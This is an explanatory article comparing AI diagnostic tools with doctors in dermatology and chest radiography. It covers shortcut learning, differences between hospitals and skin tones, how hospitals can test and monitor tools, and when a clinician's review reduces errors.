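Some comparisons still involve very few doctors. *A Comparison of Skin Lesions' Diagnoses* (Mevorach, Farcomeni and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial-style image classifier with one expert dermatologist and one non-expert. The software had a sensitivity of 93.59%, similar to theirs, and a specificity of 70.42%, notably higher than theirs. Because the study included only one person at each level, it can't show whether the software is more specific than experts in general.

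Anriot and colleagues avoided that problem in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, which appeared online in June 2026 and in the July issue of *JAMA Dermatology*. According to LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 652 physicians completed 1,092 tests drawn from 1,117 cases. Each case included an ordinary photograph, a dermoscopy image, the patient's demographic details and the history of the lesion. The researchers deliberately kept rare and difficult lesions, and images of uneven quality, in the set.

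Luc Thomas, one of the senior researchers, said in the HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that earlier comparisons had been "kind of unfair to human beings". In many of them, the only choice was between a melanoma and a mole. His team took its cases from a test it had long used with students. They included many other diagnoses, such as Merkel cell tumours, a rare skin cancer.

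The researchers tested a first-generation convolutional network and two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model for dermatology. PanDerm's developers pretrained it on more than two million images from 11 institutions, according to *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025). The pretraining was self-supervised, meaning the model learned patterns in the images without diagnostic labels. One version of PanDerm received only the dermoscopy image, and the other also received the photograph and patient details. The main measure was how often each reader chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine.

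| Reader | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years of dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopy image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photograph and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| First-generation convolutional network | 56.7% |

The older kind of network, on which the 2017 claims were based, did worse than even the least experienced group of physicians. This suggests that early results depended heavily on a narrow choice of lesions, although the Stanford network was trained on different data and might not have failed the same test.

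PanDerm did much better. Its image-only version statistically matched physicians with three to ten years of experience. Smith (2026), in *Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses*, also reports that it beat physicians with less than three years' experience, 72.2% to 68.2%. The 68.2% probably covers only those with one to three years, because an average that included the weakest group is unlikely to be higher than the 65.9% for all physicians.

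The physicians as a whole were fairly inexperienced. Smith gives their median age as 33, which helps explain how PanDerm could score higher than the average physician but lower than the specialists. The specialists' lead was also small compared with the variation among them. Their scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so if the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the tests taken by the most experienced group would fall below PanDerm's average.

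Extra information made PanDerm perform worse. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the researchers suspect the model had learned from close-up photographs, while those in the test were taken from further away and showed more of the surroundings. A photograph of the whole foot gives a doctor useful context but differs from the images used to train a model on close-ups. Many of the cancers that both versions missed seemed to be on acral skin (the palms, soles and nail areas), perhaps because public training collections contain few melanomas from those sites.

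Most of the physicians in the study were French, most of the patients were of European origin, and darker skin was underrepresented. The study was also not fully independent of PanDerm's developers. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) lists Harald Kittler and Zongyuan Ge among the study's authors, and both also co-wrote the paper that introduced PanDerm. That overlap would more likely favour PanDerm than the doctors. Thomas, however, teaches dermoscopy and says he started the study partly because students asked whether they still needed to learn it.

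### Cancer or not, and which disease

PanDerm did best on the simpler task of telling benign lesions from malignant ones. Its image-only version had a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for physicians, and an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' consensus. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, compared with 0.65. The most experienced dermatologists were still better at naming the disease.

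One reason is that a wrong diagnosis can still be right about whether a lesion is benign or malignant. A model that calls a basal cell carcinoma a squamous cell carcinoma names the wrong disease but correctly identifies a cancer. Suppose a model names 72 of 100 lesions correctly, and 20 of its 28 mistakes are of this kind, with the wrong disease but the right category. It then sorts 92 lesions correctly into benign and malignant. A dermatologist who names 74 correctly does better on diagnosis, but if she mistakes 18 benign lesions for cancers, she sorts only 82 correctly.

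Dermatologists' false positives are partly deliberate. McNulty reports that the human readers accepted lower specificity to avoid missing cancers. Balanced accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so it lowers doctors' scores for a preference that most patients would share.

Caution doesn't explain the whole difference. PanDerm's balanced accuracy of 0.82 and specificity of 94% imply a sensitivity of about 70%. The same calculation gives about 65% for the physicians, so the average physician missed slightly more cancers despite raising far more false alarms. Dermatology Times describes physicians as more sensitive than the AI. That is true of the most experienced dermatologists, who had the highest sensitivity of any group, but it cannot be true of the average physician if these figures are right.

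Some of the apparent contradiction also comes from comparing AI with different groups of doctors. PanDerm did better than the average physician at both tasks, but it did worse than the specialists at naming the disease and missed more cancers than they did.

A sensitivity of 70% would be poor for a tool that decides who gets a biopsy, since it would miss three in ten cancers. PanDerm's AUC suggests that a lower threshold could catch many of those cancers while avoiding biopsies of many harmless lesions. Someone would have to choose that threshold and then test it on new patients.

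### Choosing a threshold and testing it on the same lesions

Dermatologists at the Mayo Clinic use DEXI, software that scores dermoscopy images from 0 to 10 and shows how features such as asymmetry, border and colour contributed to each score. In a study there, researchers compared DEXI scores with biopsy results for 261 lesions from 178 patients, according to HealthDay (2026). The average score was 2.5 for the 160 benign lesions, 7.8 for the 65 skin cancers other than melanoma, and 6.0 for the 14 melanomas. The remaining 22 lesions fell outside these three groups. With a threshold of 3.0, sensitivity was 93.7% and specificity was 75%.

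The researchers seem to have chosen the 3.0 threshold using these same lesions. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la herramienta con IA que podría ser clave* (2026) says they based it on the difference between the groups' scores, and HealthDay reports that they identified it from their findings. If so, the sensitivity and specificity are not an independent test of the threshold, because they were calculated on the cases used to set it.

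Suppose the lowest-scoring cancer in a study scores 3.1. The researchers set the threshold at 3.0 and catch it. Among the next hundred patients, a very similar cancer may score 2.8 and be missed. A threshold chosen to suit one group of lesions depends on chance gaps in their scores, and those gaps will be elsewhere in the next group. With a single threshold and more than 200 lesions, the resulting overestimate of accuracy is probably modest. It can be much larger for a small subgroup, and in this study the most dangerous cancer was the smallest subgroup.

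A sensitivity of 93.7% corresponds to 74 of the 79 cancers, so DEXI missed five. Depending on how many of those five were melanomas, it caught between 9 (64%) and all 14 of the melanomas, with the same overall sensitivity. Melanomas had lower average scores than the other cancers, and UA.News' *Mayo Clinic assesses AI for skin biopsy decisions* reports that the software was less accurate on early melanomas, so there is reason to worry that all five were melanomas.

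Researchers in Barcelona ran a more informative test, reported in *External Validation and Characterization of a Convolutional Neural Network* (Serra-García, Ferrera and colleagues, 2026). They fixed three thresholds in advance and applied version 2.1 of DEXI to lesions from 423 people at high risk of melanoma. One of the researchers works for Canfield, which makes the software.

| Threshold | Sensitivity, all cancers | Specificity, all benign lesions | Sensitivity, melanoma |
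|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 94.9% | 71.4% | 87.2% |
| 2.5 | 89.8% | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| 3.5 | 81.4% | 90.3% | 64.1% |

Mayo's threshold of 3.0 lies between the last two rows. In Barcelona, it would have caught between 81% and 90% of all cancers, compared with 93.7% at Mayo. It would have caught between 64% and 78% of Barcelona's melanomas.

Most of the gap in sensitivity between Mayo and Barcelona may come from the kinds of cancer each clinic saw. Melanomas, which DEXI detects less reliably than other skin cancers, made up 35% of the cancers in Barcelona but only 18% at Mayo. Reweighting the Barcelona results to Mayo's mix of cancers gives a sensitivity of 86% to 93% at a threshold of 3.0, just below Mayo's figure. Mayo's fitted threshold, chance and other differences between the clinics may explain the rest.

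The choice of benign lesions matters at least as much. Most of the Barcelona moles had never been removed, and the researchers counted them as benign because they had stayed stable during follow-up. At the 1.5 threshold, DEXI cleared 76% of those moles but only 47% of the moles that doctors had removed. A doctor considering a biopsy is looking at the second kind. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes a study of another product, DERM+, on lesions that doctors had already selected for biopsy. Sensitivity for melanoma was 93.7%, but specificity was even lower than DEXI's, at 24.4%, so the software flagged about three in four of the harmless lesions. Those figures exclude 82 of the 1,074 lesions because their images failed the software's quality check.

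Jenny Link, an author of the Mayo study, called 3.0 a potential threshold and said the tool needs further validation. In a Mayo Clinic news release quoted by HealthDay, she also said she can now "confidently use the score" as one piece of information. The study gives a dermatologist some idea of what a score of 2 or 8 means, but much less support for leaving a changing mole in place because it scored 2.9, especially as DEXI does not account for the patient's age or history of melanoma.

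### General-purpose chatbots

The systems described so far were all built or adapted for medical images. General-purpose chatbots can also suggest a diagnosis from a photograph, and patients can use them without a doctor. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?* compared four of these chatbots with 17 dermatologists at diagnosing nail disorders from pictures. The dermatologists were right 70.6% of the time, Gemini 35%, ChatGPT and Claude 25% each, and Grok 15%. When answers also counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the listed alternatives, the dermatologists scored 80.3% and the chatbots together scored 35%.

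The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the chatbots means little. The percentages and their margins of error fit a test of 20 cases, which would make Gemini's lead over ChatGPT only two cases. The results also list the chatbots only by product name. Companies regularly replace the models behind those names, sometimes with much stronger ones, so the scores may not apply to later versions. Nail disease is also a specialty within dermatology. Even the residents, who are qualified doctors training as dermatologists, were right only 58.3% of the time, compared with 85% for the nail experts.

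### Errors that doctors and software share

In all these comparisons, the doctors and the software worked separately, but a hospital that buys the software usually wants them to work together. Their average scores then matter less than whether they make mistakes on the same patients. If a model and a dermatologist each miss 10 of 100 melanomas, and none of the missed melanomas are the same, each could in principle catch all of the other's mistakes. The 2017 skin-cancer study did not report whether the software and the dermatologists made mistakes on the same patients.

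*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* gives some evidence that AI and dermatologists find the same images difficult. Its researchers compared dermoscopy images that both neural networks and expert dermatologists consistently misclassified with a control set. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The kappa between the dermatologists' answers and the correct labels was 0.61 on the control images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images, so they were not all making the same mistake. Poor image quality explained only part of the difficulty.

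The researchers picked these images because they were difficult, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of a system's errors are of this kind. Other errors may be easy to spot. If PanDerm missed a melanoma on the sole of a foot because it lacked similar training images, a dermatologist would probably notice it.

Studies like that of Anriot and colleagues already collect the data needed to estimate the catch rate, the share of the software's errors that a doctor corrects. For each lesion the software got wrong, researchers could report how many doctors got it right on their own. That would give a rough estimate of the best catch rate to expect. The actual rate could well be lower, because a dermatologist who would have recognised a melanoma unaided may change her mind after the software labels it harmless.

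## Tests on other hospitals, other patients and altered images

Developers usually test a network on images they held back from the collection used to train it. A good result shows that the network can handle more images from the same source. It may do worse at a hospital that buys the tool, which has its own scanners, patients and ways of treating them. External validation, or testing on patients from places that supplied none of the training data, can reveal this before the tool goes into use. It can still miss a network's reliance on shortcuts that work equally well in every hospital.

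### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

A year after CheXNet, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the network to test whether its accuracy carried over from one hospital to another (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Rajpurkar and colleagues had used the NIH images for CheXNet. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained versions of the network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and kept all the Indiana images for testing.

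| Training images | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The small losses in the first two rows could be due to chance, because the Indiana collection had only 39 pneumonia cases. The losses between the two larger collections were clearer. The score of the network trained at NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the score of the one trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH.

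The last row shows the largest drop, mostly because its starting figure is inflated. Zech and colleagues trained that network on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH, and its AUC was 0.931 on a test that mixed X-rays from the two hospitals. Tested on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, no better than in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so the hospital an X-ray came from was a strong clue to its label.

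A rough calculation shows how strong that clue was. The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has pneumonia and one who doesn't, that a program ranks correctly. In the mixed test, about nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the other X-rays came from NIH. So in nearly three-quarters of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from NIH. A program that scored every Mount Sinai X-ray higher would rank all of those pairs correctly. In about another quarter, both patients came from the same hospital, and the program would get half of those right by chance, which brings the AUC to roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran such a program, which ignored the content of the images, and it scored 0.861.

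A network that the researchers trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right had an especially strong effect on its output, but it could identify the hospital without them. In a typical NIH X-ray, nearly three-quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers learned this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

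The researchers tested whether the difference in prevalence was causing the problem by drawing new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the training rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on a mixed test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The size of that fall is uncertain because there were so few Indiana cases, but the gain on the mixed test clearly did not carry over to Indiana.

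Some of the difference between the hospitals came from labeling. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. The finding about shortcuts still holds, because a network learns whatever predicts the label, whether the patients are sicker or the labels are looser.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, warns that adding data does not necessarily fix such problems and offers software that checks image collections for them before training. Accuracy can also differ between hospitals even when a tool doesn't rely on a shortcut. Much of the gap between DEXI's results at the Mayo Clinic and in Barcelona probably came from the different mix of cancers.

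### How a network learns a shortcut

In 2020, researchers built thousands of models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical X-ray model to find out what it had learned. Its 408 COVID-19 images came from a collection of figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while all 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from the older NIH collection. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the left-right marker or the position of the shoulders, therefore distinguished the COVID-19 images from the others.

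Suppose one style of marker appears in every COVID-19 image and in none of the others. At the start of training, the network gives every image a score near 0.5. Real signs of COVID-19 are faint, vary between patients and are sometimes absent. The marker has the same shape every time, so a small change to a few weights raises the scores of all the COVID-19 images and lowers the scores of the others. Training keeps that change because it reduces the loss.

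Once the network has learned to rely on the marker, further training teaches it little about lungs. The network calculates a raw output *z* and converts it to a score *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For an image with the disease, the loss is −ln(*s*), and its slope with respect to *z* is −(1 − *s*). The size of this slope determines how strongly the image changes the network's weights. It is 0.5 at a score of 0.5, but only 0.01 when the marker has raised the score to 0.99, so the training signal for learning anything else from that image is a fiftieth as strong.

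In an ordinary test set, such as a tenth of the images set aside at random, the COVID-19 images have the same marker as those in the training set. A network that recognises the marker will therefore score at least as well as one that recognises disease, even though none of the test patients were in its training data.

The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources as their training data, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from another collection. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost at least about half of their advantage over chance. A network trained on a second collection failed in the same way, although the researchers had hoped to avoid the problem by using COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative X-rays from the same region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better, and counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist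 had seen signs of COVID-19 in it didn't help either.

The researchers then altered images to see what changed the score. They swapped the markers between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. For the patient without COVID-19, the network's estimated probability of the disease rose from about 0.0001% to about 50%. For the patient with it, the estimate fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network did not rely on the marker alone. As a control, the researchers swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, which generally had much less effect. They also found that the networks had learned some real signs in the lungs, but concluded that these accounted for a minority of the accuracy.

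Even the external result may have been too favourable. Networks can detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, in images from new hospitals. Technicians often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand. If hospitals everywhere use this view for their sickest patients, a network that relies on it will pass an external test too. DeGrave and colleagues therefore argue that developers should also examine what a network responds to.

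Better data collection can prevent the worst cases. In Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study should supply images both with and without the disease, so that an image's source is less useful for predicting the diagnosis. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports careful curation. Its researchers trained networks to look for specific shortcuts. They found that image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative cases in a widely available COVID-19 collection that computer scientists had assembled, but found no such differences in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

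### Surgical ink and chest drains

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with ink before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affected a neural network, using three image sets that each showed 130 moles and melanomas. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) reports that the markings raised the melanoma scores and significantly reduced specificity, meaning the network flagged more harmless moles. Ink probably appeared more often with melanomas in the training images, as rulers did in the Stanford photographs. Unlike the ruler report, this study included a controlled comparison.

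The ink mainly caused false alarms, but a shortcut can also lead a network to miss disease. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found this with pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung can collapse. Doctors often treat it by putting a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain is a thick, obvious line on an X-ray, whereas the edge of a collapsed lung can be very faint.

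A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network that reproduced CheXNet and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without chest drains. He then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present, and 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 for the whole test set, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the network is needed for those without one, whose untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

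External validation would probably not reveal that a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, since hospitals everywhere treat the condition with drains. Zech and colleagues had already warned that a model with such a shortcut might generalise well and still have little clinical use. In an emergency department, it could miss a pneumothorax in a patient who does not yet have a drain.

Later work found the same pattern in other data. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that model confidence was consistently higher when a drain was present, for men and women and for patients with and without a pneumothorax. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, from September 2026, still uses chest drains to test methods for removing shortcuts. Its test sets contain equal numbers of X-rays with and without drains among both healthy and sick patients, so detecting a drain does not help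 a network tell the two groups of patients apart. One of the two public collections did not record which patients had drains, so the researchers trained another network to find them and discarded the X-rays it could not classify with confidence.

A model can also perform worse on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 and an overall sensitivity of 98.1%. Its sensitivity was 90.0% for subtle fractures, which radiologists are also more likely to miss. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they had little effect on the overall sensitivity.

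The newest kinds of model have a similar weakness. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose and medically adapted models that take in an image and answer in text. It found that models with good average accuracy could still fail badly on particular findings. The study repeated its main test on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, because the labels in many public collections come from written reports and are less reliable.

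### Skin tone and race

Developers train skin-lesion software on collections that contain few photographs of dark skin, on which redness and pigment look different. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested existing algorithms on a new set of photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses from patients with light and dark skin. The algorithms did worse than in their original tests, particularly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Further training on the new photographs closed the gap in performance between light and dark skin, which suggests that the gap came largely from a lack of suitable training images.

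Dermatologists were also less accurate on the photographs of dark skin. They often label training images, so their errors can pass into the software. They are also supposed to catch the software's mistakes, which they are less able to do for patients with dark skin.

Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can. The networks predicted patients' self-reported race on several types of scan and at hospitals that had supplied no training data. The researchers could not explain this by differences in body size or disease, and the networks could still predict race when the images were heavily degraded.

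Recognising race does no harm by itself, but the network can use it as another shortcut. Suppose 20% of the training X-rays from one group of patients are labelled as showing a disease, compared with 10% of those from another group. The network can reduce its average loss by giving the second group slightly lower scores. If the hospital uses the same threshold for everyone, the network will miss a larger share of the disease in the second group. The effect is worse if the 10% was too low because doctors had underdiagnosed those patients.

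Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that networks do use demographic shortcuts of this kind. Correcting for them during training reduced the differences between groups on data from the same source, but the corrected networks were often no longer the fairest at new hospitals. Networks that encoded less information about race, age and sex tended to be fairer there. A developer's report that a tool is equally accurate for all groups therefore needs checking again at each hospital.

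*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* points out that an apparent gap in accuracy between groups of patients may reflect the mix of cases in each group. Suppose a network is right about 90% of easy findings and 60% of hard ones, whoever the patient is. If 80% of one group's findings are easy and only 40% of another's, its accuracy will be 84% for the first group and 72% for the second. Case mix explains this gap, but patients in the second group still receive more wrong results. To keep case mix from affecting their comparison, the researchers sampled the same mix of findings and labels for every group.

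Recent studies have not settled how much the accuracy of current skin-cancer software differs by skin tone. Darker skin was underrepresented in the large comparison by Anriot and colleagues and in a test of phone apps published in December 2026.

### Ten skin-cancer apps

In a study that the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published on 1 December 2026, researchers led from Northwestern University tested ten publicly available apps that assess moles. According to International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*, they found 16 qualifying apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but six had disappeared by April 2026. They used photographs of 193 patients from Northwestern and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, each with one lesion. Specialists had examined tissue from every lesion and found that 83 were cancerous or precancerous, including 20 melanomas, and 110 were benign.

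The researchers set targets of at least 90% sensitivity and at least 80% specificity. HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026) reports that two apps met the sensitivity target and one met the specificity target, but none met both. Sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%, so the most sensitive app missed three of the 83 lesions and the least sensitive missed 48. Specificity ranged from 0% to 80%.

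The results for melanoma were more extreme. One app missed all 20 melanomas. Two others caught all 20 but had specificities of 13.9% and 14.5%, which correspond to clearing 24 and 25 of the 173 other lesions. Of those 173, 63 were other cancers and precancers and 110 were benign. Even if every lesion these two apps cleared was benign, each cleared fewer than a quarter of the benign ones. A person who used either app on several moles would almost certainly have at least one flagged.

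Twenty melanomas is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the worst app is unreliable. That app caught none of them, so its true sensitivity is at most about 16% by the Wilson formula. By the same formula, the true sensitivity of the two apps that caught all 20 could be as low as 84%.

Trained clinic staff took the photographs, probably in better light and focus than people manage at home, so the apps may do worse in ordinary use. But all the benign lesions had been suspicious enough for a doctor to take tissue, and the apps might clear more of the ordinary moles that most people would photograph, as DEXI did in Barcelona. The study included too few patients with dark skin to show how the apps perform for them. The researchers did not name the apps, so readers cannot look up the one they use. The results also do not show why the apps failed.

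An app that met both targets could still be a poor screening tool. In the study, 43% of the lesions were cancerous or precancerous. If only 1% of the moles that people photograph at home were cancerous or precancerous, an app with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% would be correct for only about one in 23 of the lesions it flagged.

Someone using an app alone usually can't check its answer. According to International Business Times, Murad Alam, the study's senior author, said that the greatest danger is a melanoma that the app confidently labels harmless. A person who gets a false alarm usually sees a doctor, who can correct it, but a person who gets a false all-clear may not see one until the mole has changed further.

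### What a clinician could notice in one case

Ink, rulers and arrows are visible in the image. A dermatologist who knows that ink raises melanoma scores can clean the skin, take another picture and see whether the score falls. If she doesn't know this, the high score looks like a finding about the mole. Clinicians can only learn about such a shortcut from a study in which researchers altered or compared images.

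The chest-drain problem is harder to catch because the dangerous cases are patients without drains, and the absence of a drain doesn't look unusual on an X-ray. The radiologist therefore has no sign that the network's negative result is less reliable than usual. She can find the pneumothorax only by reading the X-ray herself. Even if she finds it, she won't know from that one error that the network tends to miss pneumothorax in patients without drains.

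Differences between hospitals give a doctor little sign that a tool may be less accurate. Networks can identify a hospital from traces spread across most of the image, and can predict race from signs that radiologists do not see. A doctor can see that a patient has dark skin, and she may know that the software was trained on few such patients, but the score for that patient looks like any other. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, the software misses one more of every ten patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 1%, that is one more miss in every 1,000 patients, which a doctor would not notice from her own cases.

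### What local testing and monitoring can do

A hospital can test a new tool on its own past images of patients with known diagnoses before anyone relies on the results. It should calculate accuracy separately for each scanner and department, because pooling them can inflate the figure, as Zech and colleagues found. It also needs separate figures for different patient groups and for treated and untreated disease.

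The number of patients with the disease limits how closely a hospital can estimate a tool's sensitivity. If a tool catches 45 of 50 cancers, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If it catches 180 of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%. At a prevalence of 1%, a hospital needs about 5,000 examinations to collect 50 cancers. If one patient in twenty has dark skin, it needs about 100,000 to collect 50 cancers in that group, assuming the same prevalence. Few hospitals have that many, so they would have to pool their data to test a tool on smaller groups.

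Once a tool is in use, the simplest thing to monitor is the share of patients it flags, because this doesn't require knowing their diagnoses. When a disease is rare, this works well for detecting a drop in specificity but badly for detecting a drop in sensitivity. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and the disease has a prevalence of 1%. The tool will flag 10.8% of patients. If a new scanner reduces its specificity to 80%, it will flag 20.7%, and the hospital will notice within days. If its sensitivity falls to 60% instead, it will flag 10.5%, almost the same share as before, even though it now misses four cases in every 1,000 patients rather than one.

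To detect lost sensitivity, the hospital has to start from patients who turned out to have the disease. For every confirmed cancer or pneumothorax, someone checks the tool's output on the earlier image. This takes far less work than rereading thousands of cleared images to find a few misses, but it leaves out disease that nobody has found yet. For slow-growing cancers, the hospital may not discover the loss until a year or more after it began.

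Someone must then look for a pattern in the misses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Specialists can decide in advance which subgroups matter and label them, but they will overlook any they did not think of. A radiologist can review the errors, as happened with the chest drains, but she has to recognise what they have in common. A program can group the images by the features the network computed and compare error rates between groups. On the pneumothorax cases, this produced a high-error group in which 17% of patients had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. This method did not separate the subgroups usefully on a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

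A hospital that finds such a pattern can change the threshold if the manufacturer allows it, stop using the tool for the affected patients, or ask the manufacturer to retrain it. It can also tell its radiologists that the software often misses a pneumothorax in patients without a chest drain, so they can disregard its negative results for those patients and read the X-rays as they would without it.

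## When a doctor's check improves on an accurate system

Whether a doctor's check leaves fewer errors than the system alone depends on the system's error rate *e*, the doctor's catch rate *c*, and her wrong-override rate *w*, which is the share of the system's correct outputs that she changes to a wrong answer.

### The condition

After the check, two kinds of error remain: the system's errors that the doctor let through, and the errors she introduced herself. As a share of all cases, they come to

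*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Without the check, the share is simply *e*. The check therefore reduces errors only if

*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *w*,

which means that more than half of the doctor's changes have to be right. Suppose she catches 50% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. For 1,000 cases:

| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 2% of cases |
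|---|---|---|
| Errors before the check | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Correct outputs she makes wrong | 27 | 29 |
| Errors after the check | 77 | 39 |

The doctor is equally skilled in both columns. Her check removes about a quarter of the weaker system's errors but nearly doubles the better system's, because the better system gives her fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to override by mistake. For these values of *c* and *w*, her check stops helping once the system's error rate falls below *w*/(*c* + *w*), or 5.7%. To improve on a system that is wrong in 2% of cases, she would have to override no more than about 1% of its correct outputs.

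### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The condition gives every error equal weight, but a missed cancer usually does far more harm than a needless recall. Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads 10,000 screening mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. It misses 6 cancers and raises 497 false alarms. If the same doctor checks every output, an average of 4.6 missed cancers and 532 false alarms remain. Her check increases the total number of errors, but it finds 1.4 more cancers, with about 25 more needless recalls for each. In the Danish simulation by Elhakim and colleagues, the lower of two thresholds led to about 17 more recalls for each extra cancer found. A programme might reasonably accept 25, although lowering the system's threshold could find the extra cancers with fewer needless recalls.

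Real readers show the same conflict between the two counts. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared a commercial AI system with three breast radiologists on 758 mammograms, half from women who had cancer. The radiologists double-read every mammogram without the system, then again with it six weeks later.

| | Missed cancers (of 379) | False alarms (of 379) | All errors |
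|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 118 | 15 | 133 |
| Radiologists alone | 72 | 124 | 196 |
| Radiologists with AI | 95 | 53 | 148 |

The radiologists' check on the AI raised total errors from 133 to 148. They missed 23 fewer cancers but added 38 false alarms. The ratio of false alarms to extra cancers found would be much higher in real screening, where healthy women vastly outnumber women with cancer. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the same rates would mean about 270 needless recalls for each extra cancer found. Radiologists in a real programme would recall fewer healthy women, though. Those who originally read these mammograms had a specificity of 98%, compared with 67% for the study's readers without AI.

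### Shared errors and growing trust

A catch rate of 50% may be optimistic if the doctor and the system make mistakes on the same cases. If the system misses ten cancers and the doctor would have missed six of them herself, she can catch at most four, a rate of 40%. With *w* at 3%, that rate is enough to improve on a system that is wrong in 10% of cases, where she must catch more than 27% of the errors, but not on one that is wrong in 5%, where she must catch more than 57%.

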